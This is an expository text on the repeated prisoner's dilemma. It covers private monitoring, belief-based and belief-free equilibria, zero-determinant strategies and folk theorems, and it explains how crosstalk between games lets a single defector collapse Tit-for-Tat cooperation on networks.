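Bhaskar and van Damme illustrate the difficulty with an example of two traders who exchange fruit twice. In each round a trader can send good fruit, send bad fruit or stay out of the market. Suppose, for example, that good fruit costs the sender 1 more than bad fruit and is worth 3 more to the recipient. Exchanging bad fruit still leaves each trader 2 better off than not trading. Preparing to trade costs money, so a trader who expects the other to stay out does best to stay out too. Good fruit occasionally spoils on the way.

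Nobody sends good fruit in the second round, because there is no later round to be rewarded in. The traders could still use the second round to enforce good behaviour in the first, by exchanging bad fruit if both first deliveries arrived in good condition and staying out otherwise. This works if both traders can see both deliveries. Someone who sends bad fruit in the first round saves 1 but loses 2 in the second. Honest traders sometimes punish each other because fruit has spoiled, but only rarely if spoilage is rare.

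The arrangement collapses if each trader sees only the fruit they receive. Suppose Alice sends good fruit and receives bad fruit. If Bob is following the agreed strategy, he sent good fruit, so it must have spoiled. Her own fruit probably reached him in good condition, so he is probably about to trade again. She would lose the gains from trade by staying out, so she ignores the bad fruit. But then Bob has no reason to send good fruit.

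A telephone call would not help. A complaint can deter cheating only if it makes the second round worse for the cheat, and in this game that also makes it worse for the person complaining. Alice believes that Bob's fruit spoiled, so she does not complain.

Bhaskar and van Damme conclude that under private monitoring "cooperation requires defection", because Alice will punish a bad signal only if there is a real chance that Bob cheated. They find an equilibrium in which traders send good fruit with some probability, but its payoffs stay well below those of full cooperation even when spoilage is extremely rare. Payoffs approach the efficient level only if the traders can also base their second-round choice on a random event that both see, such as a coin toss.

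The same reasoning rules out Grim in a game with no fixed end. Suppose η = 0.05 and Alice is sure that Bob began by cooperating. If her first signal is bad, she knows she misread him. He is still cooperating unless he also misread her, so she is 95% sure that he is. After a long run of good signals, she is only 94.7% sure, because Bob could have misread her at any time. Under Grim, she defects in the first case and cooperates in the second, although she has more reason to trust him in the first.

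TFT isn't an equilibrium either. As with slips, a player whose partner uses TFT does better by always cooperating. When b = 3 and c = 1, always cooperating earns 1.85 per round at this error rate, while playing TFT earns 1.

### Belief-based equilibria

Players can make a bad signal informative again by sometimes defecting from the start. *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring* (Sekiguchi, 1997) used this idea to construct the first equilibrium known to come close to full cooperation under private monitoring. The proof required small errors, patient players and a condition on the payoffs. *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and Obara, 2000) extended the result to every prisoner's dilemma and to games with more than two players.

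In their basic construction, each player privately randomizes before the first round, choosing Grim with probability π and ALLD otherwise. From then on, a player keeps track of the probability μ that the partner is still cooperating. If Alice cooperates and sees a defection, Bayes' rule changes her μ to

μη(1 − η) / (μη + (1 − μ)(1 − η)).

The denominator is the probability that she sees a defection, either because Bob cooperated and she misread him or because he defected. The numerator is the probability that Bob cooperated, she misread him and he read her correctly, which is the only way he could still be cooperating in the next round.

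Take δ = 0.4 and η = 0.05, again with b = 3 and c = 1. Grim and ALLD then earn the same if the partner chooses Grim with probability 0.89, so players are willing to randomize at that value of π. The table shows how sure Alice is that Bob will cooperate next, given that she has cooperated so far:

| Alice's signals | Bob certainly starts with Grim | Bob starts with Grim with probability 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
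| **Bad in the first round** | 95% | 28% |
| **Good in the first round** | 95% | 94% |
| **Good for many rounds** | 95% | 95% |
| **Good for many rounds, then bad** | 46% | 46% |

Alice does better to cooperate if she is more than 89% sure, and to defect otherwise. When Bob certainly starts with Grim, she learns nothing from the first signal and would cooperate whatever she saw. When he randomizes, she wants to follow Grim after every signal. But both players then start out cooperating only 79% of the time, and each earns an average total of 2.7, compared with 3.3 from full cooperation. As errors become rarer, π can be closer to 1 and the loss shrinks.

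Oddly, this construction fails if players are very patient. A patient player would give another chance to a partner whose cooperation is in doubt, so the threat in Grim is not credible at high values of π. Grim also loses the benefits of cooperation in a long game, because a false signal will eventually end it. Compte (2002), in *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private*, proved that if players never return to cooperation after defecting, their equilibrium payoffs approach the mutual-defection payoff as they become more patient.

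Bhaskar and Obara offer two remedies. Players can use a random event that they both see to decide when to start over. Without such an event, they can treat a long game as several shorter ones. At δ = 0.99, for example, Alice and Bob could play 91 separate games in rotation, responding in each only to what happened in that game. The chance of continuing from one round of a given game to the next is then 0.99⁹¹, or about 0.4. A false signal ends cooperation in only one of the 91 games.

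### Belief-free equilibria

In the other solution, players do not need to guess what their partner saw. *The repeated prisoner's dilemma with imperfect private monitoring* (Piccione, 2002) and *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ely and Välimäki, 1999) construct equilibria in which each player randomizes to keep the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) gives the general definition, which requires that after every private history, each player's strategy for the rest of the game is optimal whatever the player believes about the partner's history.

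Reactive strategies provide a simple example in the donation game. Suppose Alice cooperates with probability p after seeing cooperation and q after seeing defection. Since perception errors shrink p − q by the factor 1 − 2η, an act of cooperation is worth b(1 − 2η)(p − q) to Bob and costs him c. He is indifferent if the two are equal:

p − q = c / (b(1 − 2η)).

A strategy that meets this condition is an equalizer, meaning it fixes the partner's payoff. Lesigang and colleagues proved that, in games without discounting, this holds even against partners who remember many rounds. Their result also holds with perception errors, because these errors turn one reactive strategy into another. If both players use equalizers, neither can gain by switching strategies, so the pair is in equilibrium.

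Beliefs don't matter because Bob's current move affects only Alice's later replies. If she has misread him and is about to defect, he will lose b in the next round whatever he does now. The cost of cooperating now still equals the benefit he can expect from her later replies, whether or not she misread him. Because that benefit arrives one round later, discounting changes the condition to p − q = c/(δb(1 − 2η)).

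Since p − q can't exceed 1, an equalizer exists without discounting only if η is at most (1 − c/b)/2, the same limit as for slips, or 1/3 with b = 3 and c = 1. The most cooperative equalizers have p = 1, which makes them GTFT strategies at their limit of generosity:

| Error rate η | Required p − q | q when p = 1 | Cooperation rate | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.33 | 0.67 | 100% | 2.00 |
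| **0.05** | 0.37 | 0.63 | 97% | 1.94 |
| **0.2** | 0.56 | 0.44 | 83% | 1.67 |
| **1/3** | 1.00 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |

For example, at η = 0.05, p − q must be 1/(3 × 0.9) = 0.37, so q is 0.63. Players must forgive less as signals get noisier, and at the limit of η = 1/3 only TFT remains.

### Objections to indifference

If Alice plays an equalizer strategy, she cooperates less often after a bad signal. But if Bob plays one too, she has no incentive to do this, because she earns the same whatever she does. Suppose the payoff she gives up by cooperating varies slightly from day to day, and only she knows the amount. She would then do best to cooperate on days when she gives up less and defect on days when she gives up more, regardless of what Bob did.

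Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008), in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied this problem by giving players small private payoff shocks in each round. They assumed perfect monitoring and examined the strategies with one round of memory that Ely and Välimäki had used. For almost all distributions of the shocks, no equilibrium with one round of memory in the game with shocks approaches these strategies as the shocks shrink. The equilibria can survive if players have unlimited memory in the game with shocks and the original strategies always leave some chance of either move. Unlimited memory removes the simplicity that made the strategies attractive. An equalizer with p = 1 doesn't meet the second condition, but one with p slightly below 1 does.

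Belief-based equilibria are more robust to payoff shocks, because players are indifferent only at the start and strictly prefer the prescribed move later. Bhaskar and Obara cite a result by Bhaskar in which small private differences in payoffs replace the initial randomization, so some players prefer to start by cooperating and others by defecting.

Neither type of equilibrium withstands evolution, however. Heller (2017) proved in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutants can take over from any belief-free equilibrium in which players ever cooperate, and that the population then ends up defecting. For example, when residents play the equalizer with η = 0.05 and p = 1, an ALLD mutant earns 1.94 per round against them, exactly what they earn from each other. Against a defector, a resident earns −0.65 per round and another defector earns 0, so defectors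 have an advantage as soon as there are two of them. This advantage is only 0.0065 per round when defectors make up 1% of the population, but it grows as they spread. ALLC mutants have no such advantage, since they earn 2.00 from each other while a resident earns 2.02 from them.

The belief-based equilibria of Bhaskar and Obara also fail Heller's test. Mutants who always start with ALLD earn as much against residents as residents earn against each other, and they do better against mutants than residents do.

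One reply is that players' errors may not be independent. If bad weather tends to spoil both deliveries of fruit, a trader who receives bad fruit has reason to think the other did too. Suppose η is still 0.05 but nine in ten of Alice's errors coincide with one of Bob's. After a bad first signal, she is only 10% sure that Bob will keep cooperating, even if she is certain he started with Grim, so she strictly prefers to defect. Kandori (2008) introduced weakly belief-free equilibria, in which a player needs to guess only what the partner saw in the last round. As Heller explains, Kandori later showed that with enough correlation between signals, some of these equilibria sustain substantial cooperation and are evolutionarily stable.

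Communication is another solution. In the 1990s, Compte and, separately, Kandori and Matsushima constructed equilibria in which players regularly report their signals to each other. Heller argues that no mutant can gain an advantage in these equilibria, because players have strict incentives to choose the prescribed moves and are indifferent only about whether to report truthfully. In *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2023) require strict incentives throughout and identify conditions under which players can still reach a wide range of cooperative outcomes. The fruit traders could not benefit from communication because their game had a known last round.

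These replies do not cover players who misread each other independently and cannot communicate. Heller found that no mechanism then in the literature produced stable cooperation in this case, and left open whether any could. He also cited a finding by Sugaya and Takahashi that, generically, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in how accurately players observe each other. Together, the two results imply that defection is the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that is robust to changes in both monitoring and behaviour.

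That conclusion applies to exact equilibria. As with slips, GTFT players who forgive less than the limit allows can still deter defectors by a wide margin, but they give ALLC players a small advantage.

### Zero-determinant strategies under observation errors

Equalizers belong to a larger class of strategies that Press and Dyson discovered in 2012. A player who uses a zero-determinant strategy enforces a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the partner does. If s₁ is the player's payoff and s₂ the partner's, the relationship has the form

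αs₁ + βs₂ + γ = 0,

where α, β and γ are constants that depend on the strategy (γ here has nothing to do with crosstalk). An equalizer has α = 0, which fixes s₂. TFT without errors enforces s₁ = s₂, and Ueda (2025), in *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*, calls such strategies fair. Extortionate strategies give the player a fixed multiple of the partner's payoff. The grudging reciprocator (1/2, 0) is one of these when b = 3 and c = 1. It earned 5/4 against GTFT, which earned 1/4, and without errors it earns five times as much as any partner.

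Zero-determinant strategies get their name from Press and Dyson's method. They wrote a linear combination of the two players' payoffs, αs₁ + βs₂ + γ, as a ratio whose numerator is the determinant of a matrix, and looked for strategies that make two of the matrix's columns equal, since the determinant is then zero. Hao and colleagues applied this method to observation errors in 2015 and found that zero-determinant strategies still exist. Mamiya and Ichinose (2019), in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, considered every way the determinant can be zero. They proved that the only memory-one strategies that can enforce a linear relationship under errors are zero-determinant strategies and unconditional ones such as ALLC and ALLD, which rules out WSLS.

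Errors limit the payoffs players can enforce. Without errors, an equalizer in the example can hold the partner to any payoff from 0 to 2. With errors, the range runs from ηc/(1 − 2η) to b − c − ηc/(1 − 2η), or from 0.06 to 1.94 at η = 0.05. The range narrows to the single value 1 when η reaches 1/3.

With errors, extortioners are no longer guaranteed to earn at least as much as their partners. A player using (1/2, 0) with η = 0.05 sometimes mistakes a defection for cooperation and may cooperate in return. Against ALLD, this player loses 0.025 per round while the defector earns 0.075. The extortioner falls behind any partner who cooperates in fewer than about 4.5% of rounds. But a partner who switches from never cooperating to always cooperating still raises the extortioner's payoff by far more (2.55) than their own (0.35). Hao and colleagues call this contingent extortion, and proved that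 errors rule out the dominant kind, in which the extortioner never earns less than the partner.

TFT no longer equalizes payoffs. At η = 0.05, a TFT player gets −0.05 per round to ALLD's 0.15, and 2.05 to ALLC's 1.85. The two players' payoffs still have a linear relationship here, but Mamiya and Ichinose found that with observation errors, TFT enforces one only in special cases such as the donation game, not in most prisoner's dilemmas. Their numerical examples differ slightly from these because they let a player's payoff depend on the signal the player sees, but the effects of errors on all three kinds of strategy are the same in both sets of examples.

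### What the folk theorem still guarantees

According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome of a repeated game as an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than they could secure alone. In the donation game, a player can always secure 0 by defecting. The theorem therefore covers full cooperation, which gives each player 2, as well as unequal arrangements in which one player helps more often than the other. Economists first proved it for perfect monitoring and later for public signals.

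Ely and Välimäki proved the folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring, assuming that players are patient and that their signals, which may be independent, are accurate enough. Matsushima (2004), in *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, removed the accuracy requirement for independent signals. His result therefore applies to the example even at η = 0.4, where no equalizer exists.

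Such poor signals can be enough because a patient player can review many of them before responding. At η = 0.4, a partner who cooperates for 1,000 rounds produces about 600 good signals and one who defects produces about 400, while either count typically varies by only about 15 by chance. Independence also helps, because a partner who can't tell how the review is going has no reason to start defecting halfway through it. However, Heller's instability argument extends to belief-free strategies of this kind, so these equilibria may not last in an evolving population.

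Ely and colleagues showed that in most games other than the prisoner's dilemma, belief-free equilibria support too few outcomes for a folk theorem, even as errors vanish. Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, nevertheless proved the theorem for almost all two-player games in which each player can receive enough different signals. His proof does not require the players to communicate or observe a public random event.

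All of these theorems establish only that cooperative equilibria exist, and ALLD also remains an equilibrium at every error rate. The theorems allow players to be as patient as necessary, but in actual relationships both patience and accuracy are limited. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) derived an upper bound on how strong an incentive to cooperate can be, given how much players discount the future, how precise their signals are and how much their payoffs vary. Players who are more than patient enough to cooperate when they can see each other's moves may therefore be unable to cooperate when they observe each other poorly.

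## How crosstalk between games is modelled

Crosstalk can occur even when players see each other's moves accurately. When Bob defected on Alice because Charlie had defected on him, he had seen and remembered both partners' moves correctly, but he acted towards Alice on his memory of Charlie. A model of crosstalk therefore has to track what each player remembers about each partner, as well as what each player does.

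### The model step by step

In the model by Reiter and colleagues, N players sit on a network, and linked players play a repeated donation game with each other. Each player uses one reactive strategy (p, q) with all neighbours but keeps a separate memory for each. Each memory is in state C or D, which determines whether the player intends to cooperate or defect at the next meeting with that neighbour. A player may therefore intend to cooperate with some neighbours and defect against others.

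Play repeats four steps:

1. Chance selects one link, with every link equally likely, and the two players it connects play a single round.
2. Each of them picks a memory to act on. With probability 1 − γ, it is the memory for the present partner. With probability γ, it is the memory the player updated last, which may concern someone else.
3. A player who acts on C cooperates, and a player who acts on D defects.
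4. Each player updates the memory for the partner they have just met. It becomes C with probability p if the partner cooperated, and with probability q if the partner defected.

When γ is 0, players treat each partner separately, and the model reduces to a set of isolated games. When γ is 1, players always respond to the last person they met. For a player with k neighbours, that person is also the present partner one time in k, and crosstalk then makes no difference. A player with two neighbours therefore responds to the wrong person in a fraction γ/2 of rounds, and a player with 15 neighbours in a fraction 14γ/15.

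Forgiveness takes place in the fourth step. If Charlie defects against a GTFT player, that player immediately decides whether to forgive him and stores the result. If the player forgives him, the player stores a C, so crosstalk cannot carry the defection into the next game. A TFT player always stores a D after a defection.

Suppose that Alice, Bob and Charlie all play one another, that all three use TFT, and that all six memories are C. Charlie then makes a single slip:

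1. Bob meets Charlie. Bob cooperates but Charlie defects by mistake, so Bob's memory for Charlie becomes D.
2. Bob meets Alice. His memory for her is C, but because of crosstalk he acts on his latest memory, the D for Charlie. He defects, and Alice's memory for Bob becomes D. Bob's memory for Alice stays C because she cooperated.
3. Alice meets Charlie, who has never defected on her. Because of crosstalk she acts on the D she has just stored for Bob. She defects, and Charlie's memory for Alice becomes D.
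4. Bob meets Charlie again. He would normally retaliate for the slip, but because of crosstalk he acts on his latest memory, the C for Alice. Both players cooperate, and Bob's memory for Charlie returns to C.

After the third round, three of the six memories are D. Without crosstalk, only Bob's memory for Charlie would be D. Crosstalk can also carry cooperation from one game to another. In the fourth round, this ends a dispute that two TFT players could not have ended by themselves.

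### Long-run cooperation and payoffs

For a single pair of players, two equations gave the long-run cooperation rates, but with crosstalk there is one equation for every memory. Let y_ij be the long-run probability that player i's memory for player j is C. Let y_j be the average of y_jk over all of j's partners k, giving more weight to partners j meets more often.

When i and j meet, j acts on the memory for i with probability 1 − γ and on the latest memory with probability γ. Player j therefore cooperates with probability (1 − γ)y_ji + γy_j. Player i responds to this move according to (p_i, q_i), so

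y_ij = q_i + (p_i − q_i)[(1 − γ)y_ji + γy_j].

Reiter and colleagues put the unknowns on the left:

y_ij − (1 − γ)(p_i − q_i)y_ji − γ(p_i − q_i)y_j = q_i

The terms have the following meanings:

- y_ij is the probability that i's memory for j is C.
- (1 − γ)(p_i − q_i)y_ji is the part of y_ij that comes from j's treating i as i deserves. It grows with i's degree of reciprocity, p_i − q_i.
- γ(p_i − q_i)y_j is the part that comes from j's experiences with all partners, which affect i through j's crosstalk.
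- q_i is the probability that i's memory would be C even if j never cooperated.

Player i's own crosstalk has no direct effect on y_ij, because i's memory depends on what j did. How often the two players meet has no direct effect either, because the memory does not change between meetings. When γ = 0, the equation reduces to the one for a single pair.

A group of three has six such equations, and a group of 16 who all know one another has 240. The equations are linear, so a computer can solve them directly. Reiter and colleagues show that four equations are enough for a group of any size if everyone knows everyone and the group contains only two strategies. They also simulated the process 10,000 times for 4,000 rounds each, and the average payoffs agreed closely with the calculated ones.

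Player i's average payoff per game is

π_i = Σ_j (w_ij / w_i) [((1 − γ)y_ji + γy_j)b − y_ij c].

Here w_ij is the probability that the next game in the population is between i and j, and w_i is the probability that it involves i, so w_ij/w_i is the share of i's games that are with j. The first term in the square brackets is the benefit i gets when j cooperates, and the second is the cost of i's own cooperation. The cost term does not contain γ because i's crosstalk changes whom i helps but not how often i helps, averaged over all of i's partners.

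To see the equations at work, let Alice and Bob use GTFT with q = 1/3 while Charlie uses ALLD, with b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.2. Charlie never cooperates, so Alice's memory for him is C with probability 1/3. Call the probability that her memory for Bob is C a. Bob is in the same position as Alice, so the average over his two memories is (a + 1/3)/2, and the equation becomes

a = 1/3 + (2/3)[0.8a + 0.2(a + 1/3)/2],

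which gives a = 8/9. Bob's average is then 11/18, and he cooperates with Alice with probability 0.8 × 8/9 + 0.2 × 11/18 = 5/6. The table compares this case with no crosstalk and with complete crosstalk:

| | γ = 0 | γ = 0.2 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice and Bob cooperate with each other** | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| **Alice and Bob cooperate with Charlie** | 33% | 39% | 50% |
| **Payoff of Alice and of Bob** | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
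| **Charlie's payoff** | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.50 |

As crosstalk increases, Alice and Bob become less helpful to each other and more helpful to Charlie, until they treat everybody alike at γ = 1. Charlie is ahead even without crosstalk because the group is so small that Alice and Bob each play half their games with him.

Alice's payoff from Bob now depends on how Charlie treats Bob. In a larger network it would also depend on people she never meets. Krishnendu Chatterjee, who worked on the model, described this as "playing against everyone you are connected to, the whole society" in a 2018 press release from his research institute, IST Austria, titled *Researchers develop the first model to capture crosstalk in social dilemmas*.

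### Two variants

Reiter and colleagues also studied a variant in which a player affected by crosstalk acts on the memory for a randomly chosen partner instead of the most recent one. The long-run cooperation rates and payoffs are the same as in the original model. Because players meet at random, any partner may have been the most recent, so in the long run the latest memory is C with the same probability as a randomly chosen one.

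Which memory players act on when crosstalk occurs can affect how play reaches the long run. In simulations with one ALLD player among 16 and γ = 0.5, Reiter and colleagues found that defection spread faster when players acted on their latest memory than when they acted on a randomly chosen one. Under the latest-memory rule, a player who has just suffered a defection carries that memory into the next game if crosstalk occurs, whereas a random choice will often pick a memory from before defection began to spread.

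In another variant, players respond to an average of their recent experiences. Let x_ij be 1 if j cooperated the last time i and j met, and 0 if j defected. Before deciding how to treat j, player i calculates the score

(1 − γ)x_ij + γx_i,

where x_i is the average over all of i's partners, including j. Player i cooperates with probability p if the score is at least some threshold τ, and otherwise with probability q.

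In a group of 16 players who all know one another, one uses ALLD and the other 15 use this rule with p = 1 and q = 1/3. If the 15 reciprocators cooperate among themselves, each of them gives the defector a score of 14γ/15 and another reciprocator a score of 1 − γ/15. At γ = 0.5, these scores are 0.47 and 0.97. With a threshold of 0.5, only the reciprocators' score passes, so they always cooperate with each other but cooperate with the defector only a third of the time. With a threshold of 0.2, both scores pass, so the reciprocators always cooperate with the defector too. With a threshold of 0.98, neither score passes, so a single defector stops the reciprocators from always cooperating even with each other.

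Averaging therefore produces sudden changes where the original model produces gradual ones. At a threshold of 0.5, crosstalk does no harm until γ reaches about 0.54, when the defector's payoff jumps from 1 to 3. In the original model, any crosstalk reduces cooperation among GTFT players when a defector is among them. Crosstalk can do harm in both models, however. Under averaging, the gap between the two scores is 1 − γ, so more crosstalk leaves a narrower range of thresholds at which players can tell a defector from a reciprocator.

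### How crosstalk differs from errors and from reputation

Unlike slips and misperceptions, crosstalk can't start a dispute when all players have always cooperated, because every memory is C and a player who uses the wrong one still cooperates. A GTFT population without errors or defectors therefore cooperates fully at any crosstalk rate.

Even when players make errors, crosstalk does not change the average cooperation rate of a population in which everyone uses the same reactive strategy with p − q below 1. All the probabilities in the steady-state equation are then equal, and γ cancels out. If GTFT players with q = 1/3 make errors in 1% of their moves, they cooperate 97.1% of the time whether γ is 0 or 0.5. Crosstalk changes which pairs an error affects, but not the average number of defections that follow it. It changes the average cooperation rate only when players with different strategies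 meet, as when Charlie uses ALLD.

Crosstalk by itself also does not favour defection over cooperation. In the example with the three TFT players, suppose one of their six memories is at D, crosstalk makes them use a random memory, and nobody slips again. The number of D memories then changes at random, with no tendency to rise or fall, until all six memories are the same. The group ends in full defection with probability 1/6 and in full cooperation with probability 5/6.

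Errors also differ from crosstalk in which players they affect. Reiter and colleagues simulated a 5 × 5 lattice with an ALLD player at the centre and 24 players who used TFT with errors in 0.1% of moves. Without crosstalk, the defector lowered the payoffs of only its immediate neighbours. Those neighbours retaliated against the defector but kept treating their other partners as before.

Some memory failures resemble perception errors more than crosstalk. In *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks*, players with imperfect memory recall a partner's cooperation as defection, or the reverse, within the same game. Such a player can remember a defection that nobody committed, whereas under crosstalk the player remembers something that did happen, but with somebody else.

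Crosstalk is also easy to confuse with reputation-based reciprocity, because in both cases Bob's treatment of Alice depends on a game other than the one between them. Under reputation-based reciprocity, Bob defects on Alice because he saw or heard that she defected on Charlie. Crosstalk doesn't require Bob to know about other people's games, since he responds only to games he played himself.

Reputation also leads players to punish the person who defected, whereas crosstalk leads them to punish whoever they play next. Reiter and colleagues point out that reputation can support cooperation because one defection may bring retaliation from several people. The models are still related. *The Evolution of a Unified Framework of Reciprocity* recounts how work on crosstalk led members of the same team to wonder whether a similar model could combine direct reciprocity with reputation.

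### Confusion or paying forward

Crosstalk can have two different psychological causes. Bob may confuse Alice with Charlie because he has trouble remembering who did what. Or he may know that Alice has treated him kindly but still take out his anger at Charlie on her. The second case is upstream reciprocity, in which people pass on to a third person the help or harm they have received. In IST Austria's friendlier example, a customer finds that a stranger has paid for their coffee and then pays for the next person in the queue.

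Reiter and colleagues argue that the model does not need to specify the cause of crosstalk. The equations contain only the probability that a player acts on the memory of another partner, and Alice's payoff and response are the same whether Bob was confused or angry. The argument is sound for given strategies and a given γ. Leaving out the cause lets a single model describe direct reciprocity at γ = 0, upstream reciprocity at γ = 1 and any mixture in between.

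The equivalence is less convincing if γ can change. A person who deliberately pays forward can stop if it lowers their payoff, but a forgetful person can't decide to remember better. In the evolutionary simulations by Reiter and colleagues, players imitate successful values of p and q while γ stays fixed, which suits a limit on memory better than a choice. Rossetti and colleagues similarly criticise the model for assuming that games are connected without testing whether players would come to connect them.

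In *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024) made paying forward part of a player's strategy. After a game with one partner, a player in their model may revise their opinion of each person who was not involved, and the probability of doing so can evolve along with p and q. One defection can therefore worsen a player's opinion of many people, and each opinion lasts until the next revision. In the crosstalk model of Reiter and colleagues, by contrast, a borrowed memory affects only one move.

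When players could choose between direct, reputation-based and upstream reciprocity, their choices depended on payoffs and on how often they tried new strategies. In long games where players tried a random strategy in about one in ten updates, cooperators who used direct reciprocity came to dominate. Selection therefore largely removed paying forward, which a fixed γ would have preserved.

Real people might not give up paying forward so easily. Pal and colleagues suggest that the habit may have evolved for reasons other than material payoffs, and cite a neurological study that linked it to empathy. If so, a fixed rate may describe some deliberate behaviour quite well. But people who pay forward can be selective, passing on help and not harm. The model uses a single γ for both, which is easier to justify when crosstalk comes from confusion than when it is deliberate.

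### What the model assumes

Four simplifications affect how far the results apply:

- Everyone has the same crosstalk rate, however many partners they have. If people with more partners confuse them more often, comparing networks at the same γ understates the harm done by having many partners. Reiter and colleagues suggest letting γ depend on the number of neighbours or on the benefit of cooperation.
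- The network is fixed. Alice cannot stop dealing with Bob after he defects on her, and neither of them can avoid Charlie. Rossetti and colleagues cite experiments in which people readily cut their ties to uncooperative partners when they could.
- Players remember only one round with each partner. Years of cooperation from Alice leave Bob with the same C as a single kind act, so they give her no extra protection when he has just met Charlie. The model also leaves out people who hold a general grudge. Reiter and colleagues mention players who would defect on everybody as long as any of their memories was D.
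- All games are identical, with two players and the same b and c. A trivial slight from a stranger can therefore disrupt a valuable partnership as easily as a serious betrayal can. Reiter and colleagues leave games with different payoffs, and games with more than two players, to future work.

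## How one defector affects a whole population

Crosstalk affects average cooperation only when players with different strategies meet, as when one player always defects (ALLD) and the rest reciprocate. To study this, Reiter and colleagues put a single ALLD player at the centre of a 5 × 5 lattice, gave the other 24 players the same conditional strategy, and set γ = 0.5, b = 3 and c = 1.

When the 24 players used TFT, defection spread outwards from the centre until nobody cooperated. When they used GTFT with q = 1/3, only players near the defector had noticeably lower payoffs. Crosstalk caused the collapse under TFT, since without it (γ = 0) TFT players on the same lattice confined the damage to the defector's immediate neighbours.

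Reiter and colleagues also simulated groups of 16 players, each with one ALLD player, on four networks: a circle (two neighbours per player), a square lattice (four neighbours), a network with six neighbours per player, and a complete network, where everyone plays everyone. On all four, cooperation among TFT players declined towards zero at both γ = 0.05 and γ = 0.5, while GTFT players kept cooperating at a high level. Defection spread faster when crosstalk was more frequent, and it spread more slowly on the circle and the lattice than on the other two networks.

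### Why Tit-for-Tat collapses

If Alice plays TFT, each of her moves after the opening one copies somebody's last move. If that person also plays TFT, the copied move was usually a copy too, so with a full record of play, one could trace Alice's move back from player to player. Without crosstalk, the trail would alternate between Alice and one partner until it reached their opening moves. With crosstalk, each step may lead to a different partner. If the network is finite and connected, a long enough trail will almost certainly reach the defector. It ends there because an ALLD player always defects and copies nobody, so every move along the trail is a defection.

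The steady-state equation leads to the same conclusion. For TFT players, p is 1 and q is 0, so it becomes

y_ij = (1 − γ)y_ji + γy_j.

The probability that i's memory for j is C is therefore an average of the probabilities for j's own memories. If γ is above zero, all of j's memories count towards this average. Let M be the highest such probability in the whole network, and suppose i's memory for j has it. An average can equal the highest value only if everything in it does, so all of j's memories must have probability M. Each of these is an average over the memories of one of j's neighbours, so the neighbours' memories must all have probability M too. Repeating the argument covers the whole network, including the defector, who never cooperates, so M must be zero. When γ is 0, the average contains only y_ji, so the argument applies only to i and j.

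Similar results exist for models of how opinions spread. In *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, Mobilia studied people who repeatedly adopt a random neighbour's opinion, and one zealot who is biased towards a particular opinion. On an infinite line or two-dimensional grid, everyone eventually adopts the zealot's favoured opinion, because a random walk in one or two dimensions is certain to reach the zealot. In three or more dimensions, the walk may never reach the zealot, whose influence fades with distance. In *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019) proved that in a finite network, one person who never changes their mind brings everyone else to the same opinion, even if only one of the others listens to that person directly.

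These results describe the long run, which may take many games to reach. In a complete network of 16 players, the crosstalk model's update rule implies that, at γ = 0.5, the share of TFT players' memories of each other that are still C halves about every 1,400 games, or 12 meetings per pair. At γ = 0.05, halving takes about 24,000 games, or 200 meetings per pair. Any amount of crosstalk eventually destroys cooperation among TFT players, but if γ is small, their relationships may end before that happens.

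Occasional slips keep cooperation from collapsing completely, because players sometimes cooperate by mistake and others copy them. Suppose the 15 TFT players in the complete network slip in 1% of their moves. Without crosstalk, half of their memories for each other are C in the long run. The share falls to 43% when the crosstalk rate γ is 0.05 and to 20% when γ is 0.5, according to the steady-state equation.

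Cooperation can spread in the same way. Reiter and colleagues put one ALLC player at the centre of the 5 × 5 lattice, surrounded by 24 TFT players, with slips in 0.1% of everyone's moves. The TFT players were equally likely to cooperate or defect at the start, as they are in the long run among themselves. Without crosstalk, the ALLC player raised the payoffs only of the players next to it. With crosstalk at γ = 0.5, cooperation spread from the centre to the whole group.

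One player who always makes the same move can therefore determine whether a group of TFT players cooperates. In a complete network of 16 players with γ = 0.5 and slips in 0.1% of moves, one player who always defects reduces the others' cooperation with each other from 50% to about 3%, while one who always cooperates raises it to about 97%.

If a group contains both ALLC and ALLD players, the outcome depends on which of them a trail of copied moves reaches first. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, analysed the corresponding case for opinions, in which several stubborn people disagree. Everyone else's opinion keeps fluctuating, although each person's expected opinion approaches a weighted average of their neighbours' expected opinions. TFT players in a complete network with one ALLC and one ALLD player would likewise keep switching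 between cooperation and defection, cooperating half the time on average.

### Generous Tit-for-Tat in a complete network

GTFT players usually forgive before a trail from the defector gets far. The steady-state equation has a short solution in a complete network where N − 1 players use GTFT and one uses ALLD. Let a be the probability that one GTFT player's memory for another is C. Since the defector never cooperates, a GTFT player's memory for the defector is C with probability q.

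When crosstalk occurs, a player is equally likely to act on the memory for any of the N − 1 partners. The probability that a player acts on the memory for one particular partner because of crosstalk is therefore g = γ/(N − 1). When two GTFT players meet, each acts on the memory for the defector with probability g, and otherwise on a memory for a GTFT player. This gives

a = q + (1 − q)[(1 − g)a + gq],

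and solving for a gives

a = q(1 + g(1 − q)) / (q + g(1 − q)).

Setting q = 0 makes a zero for any γ above zero and any group size, which is the TFT collapse again.

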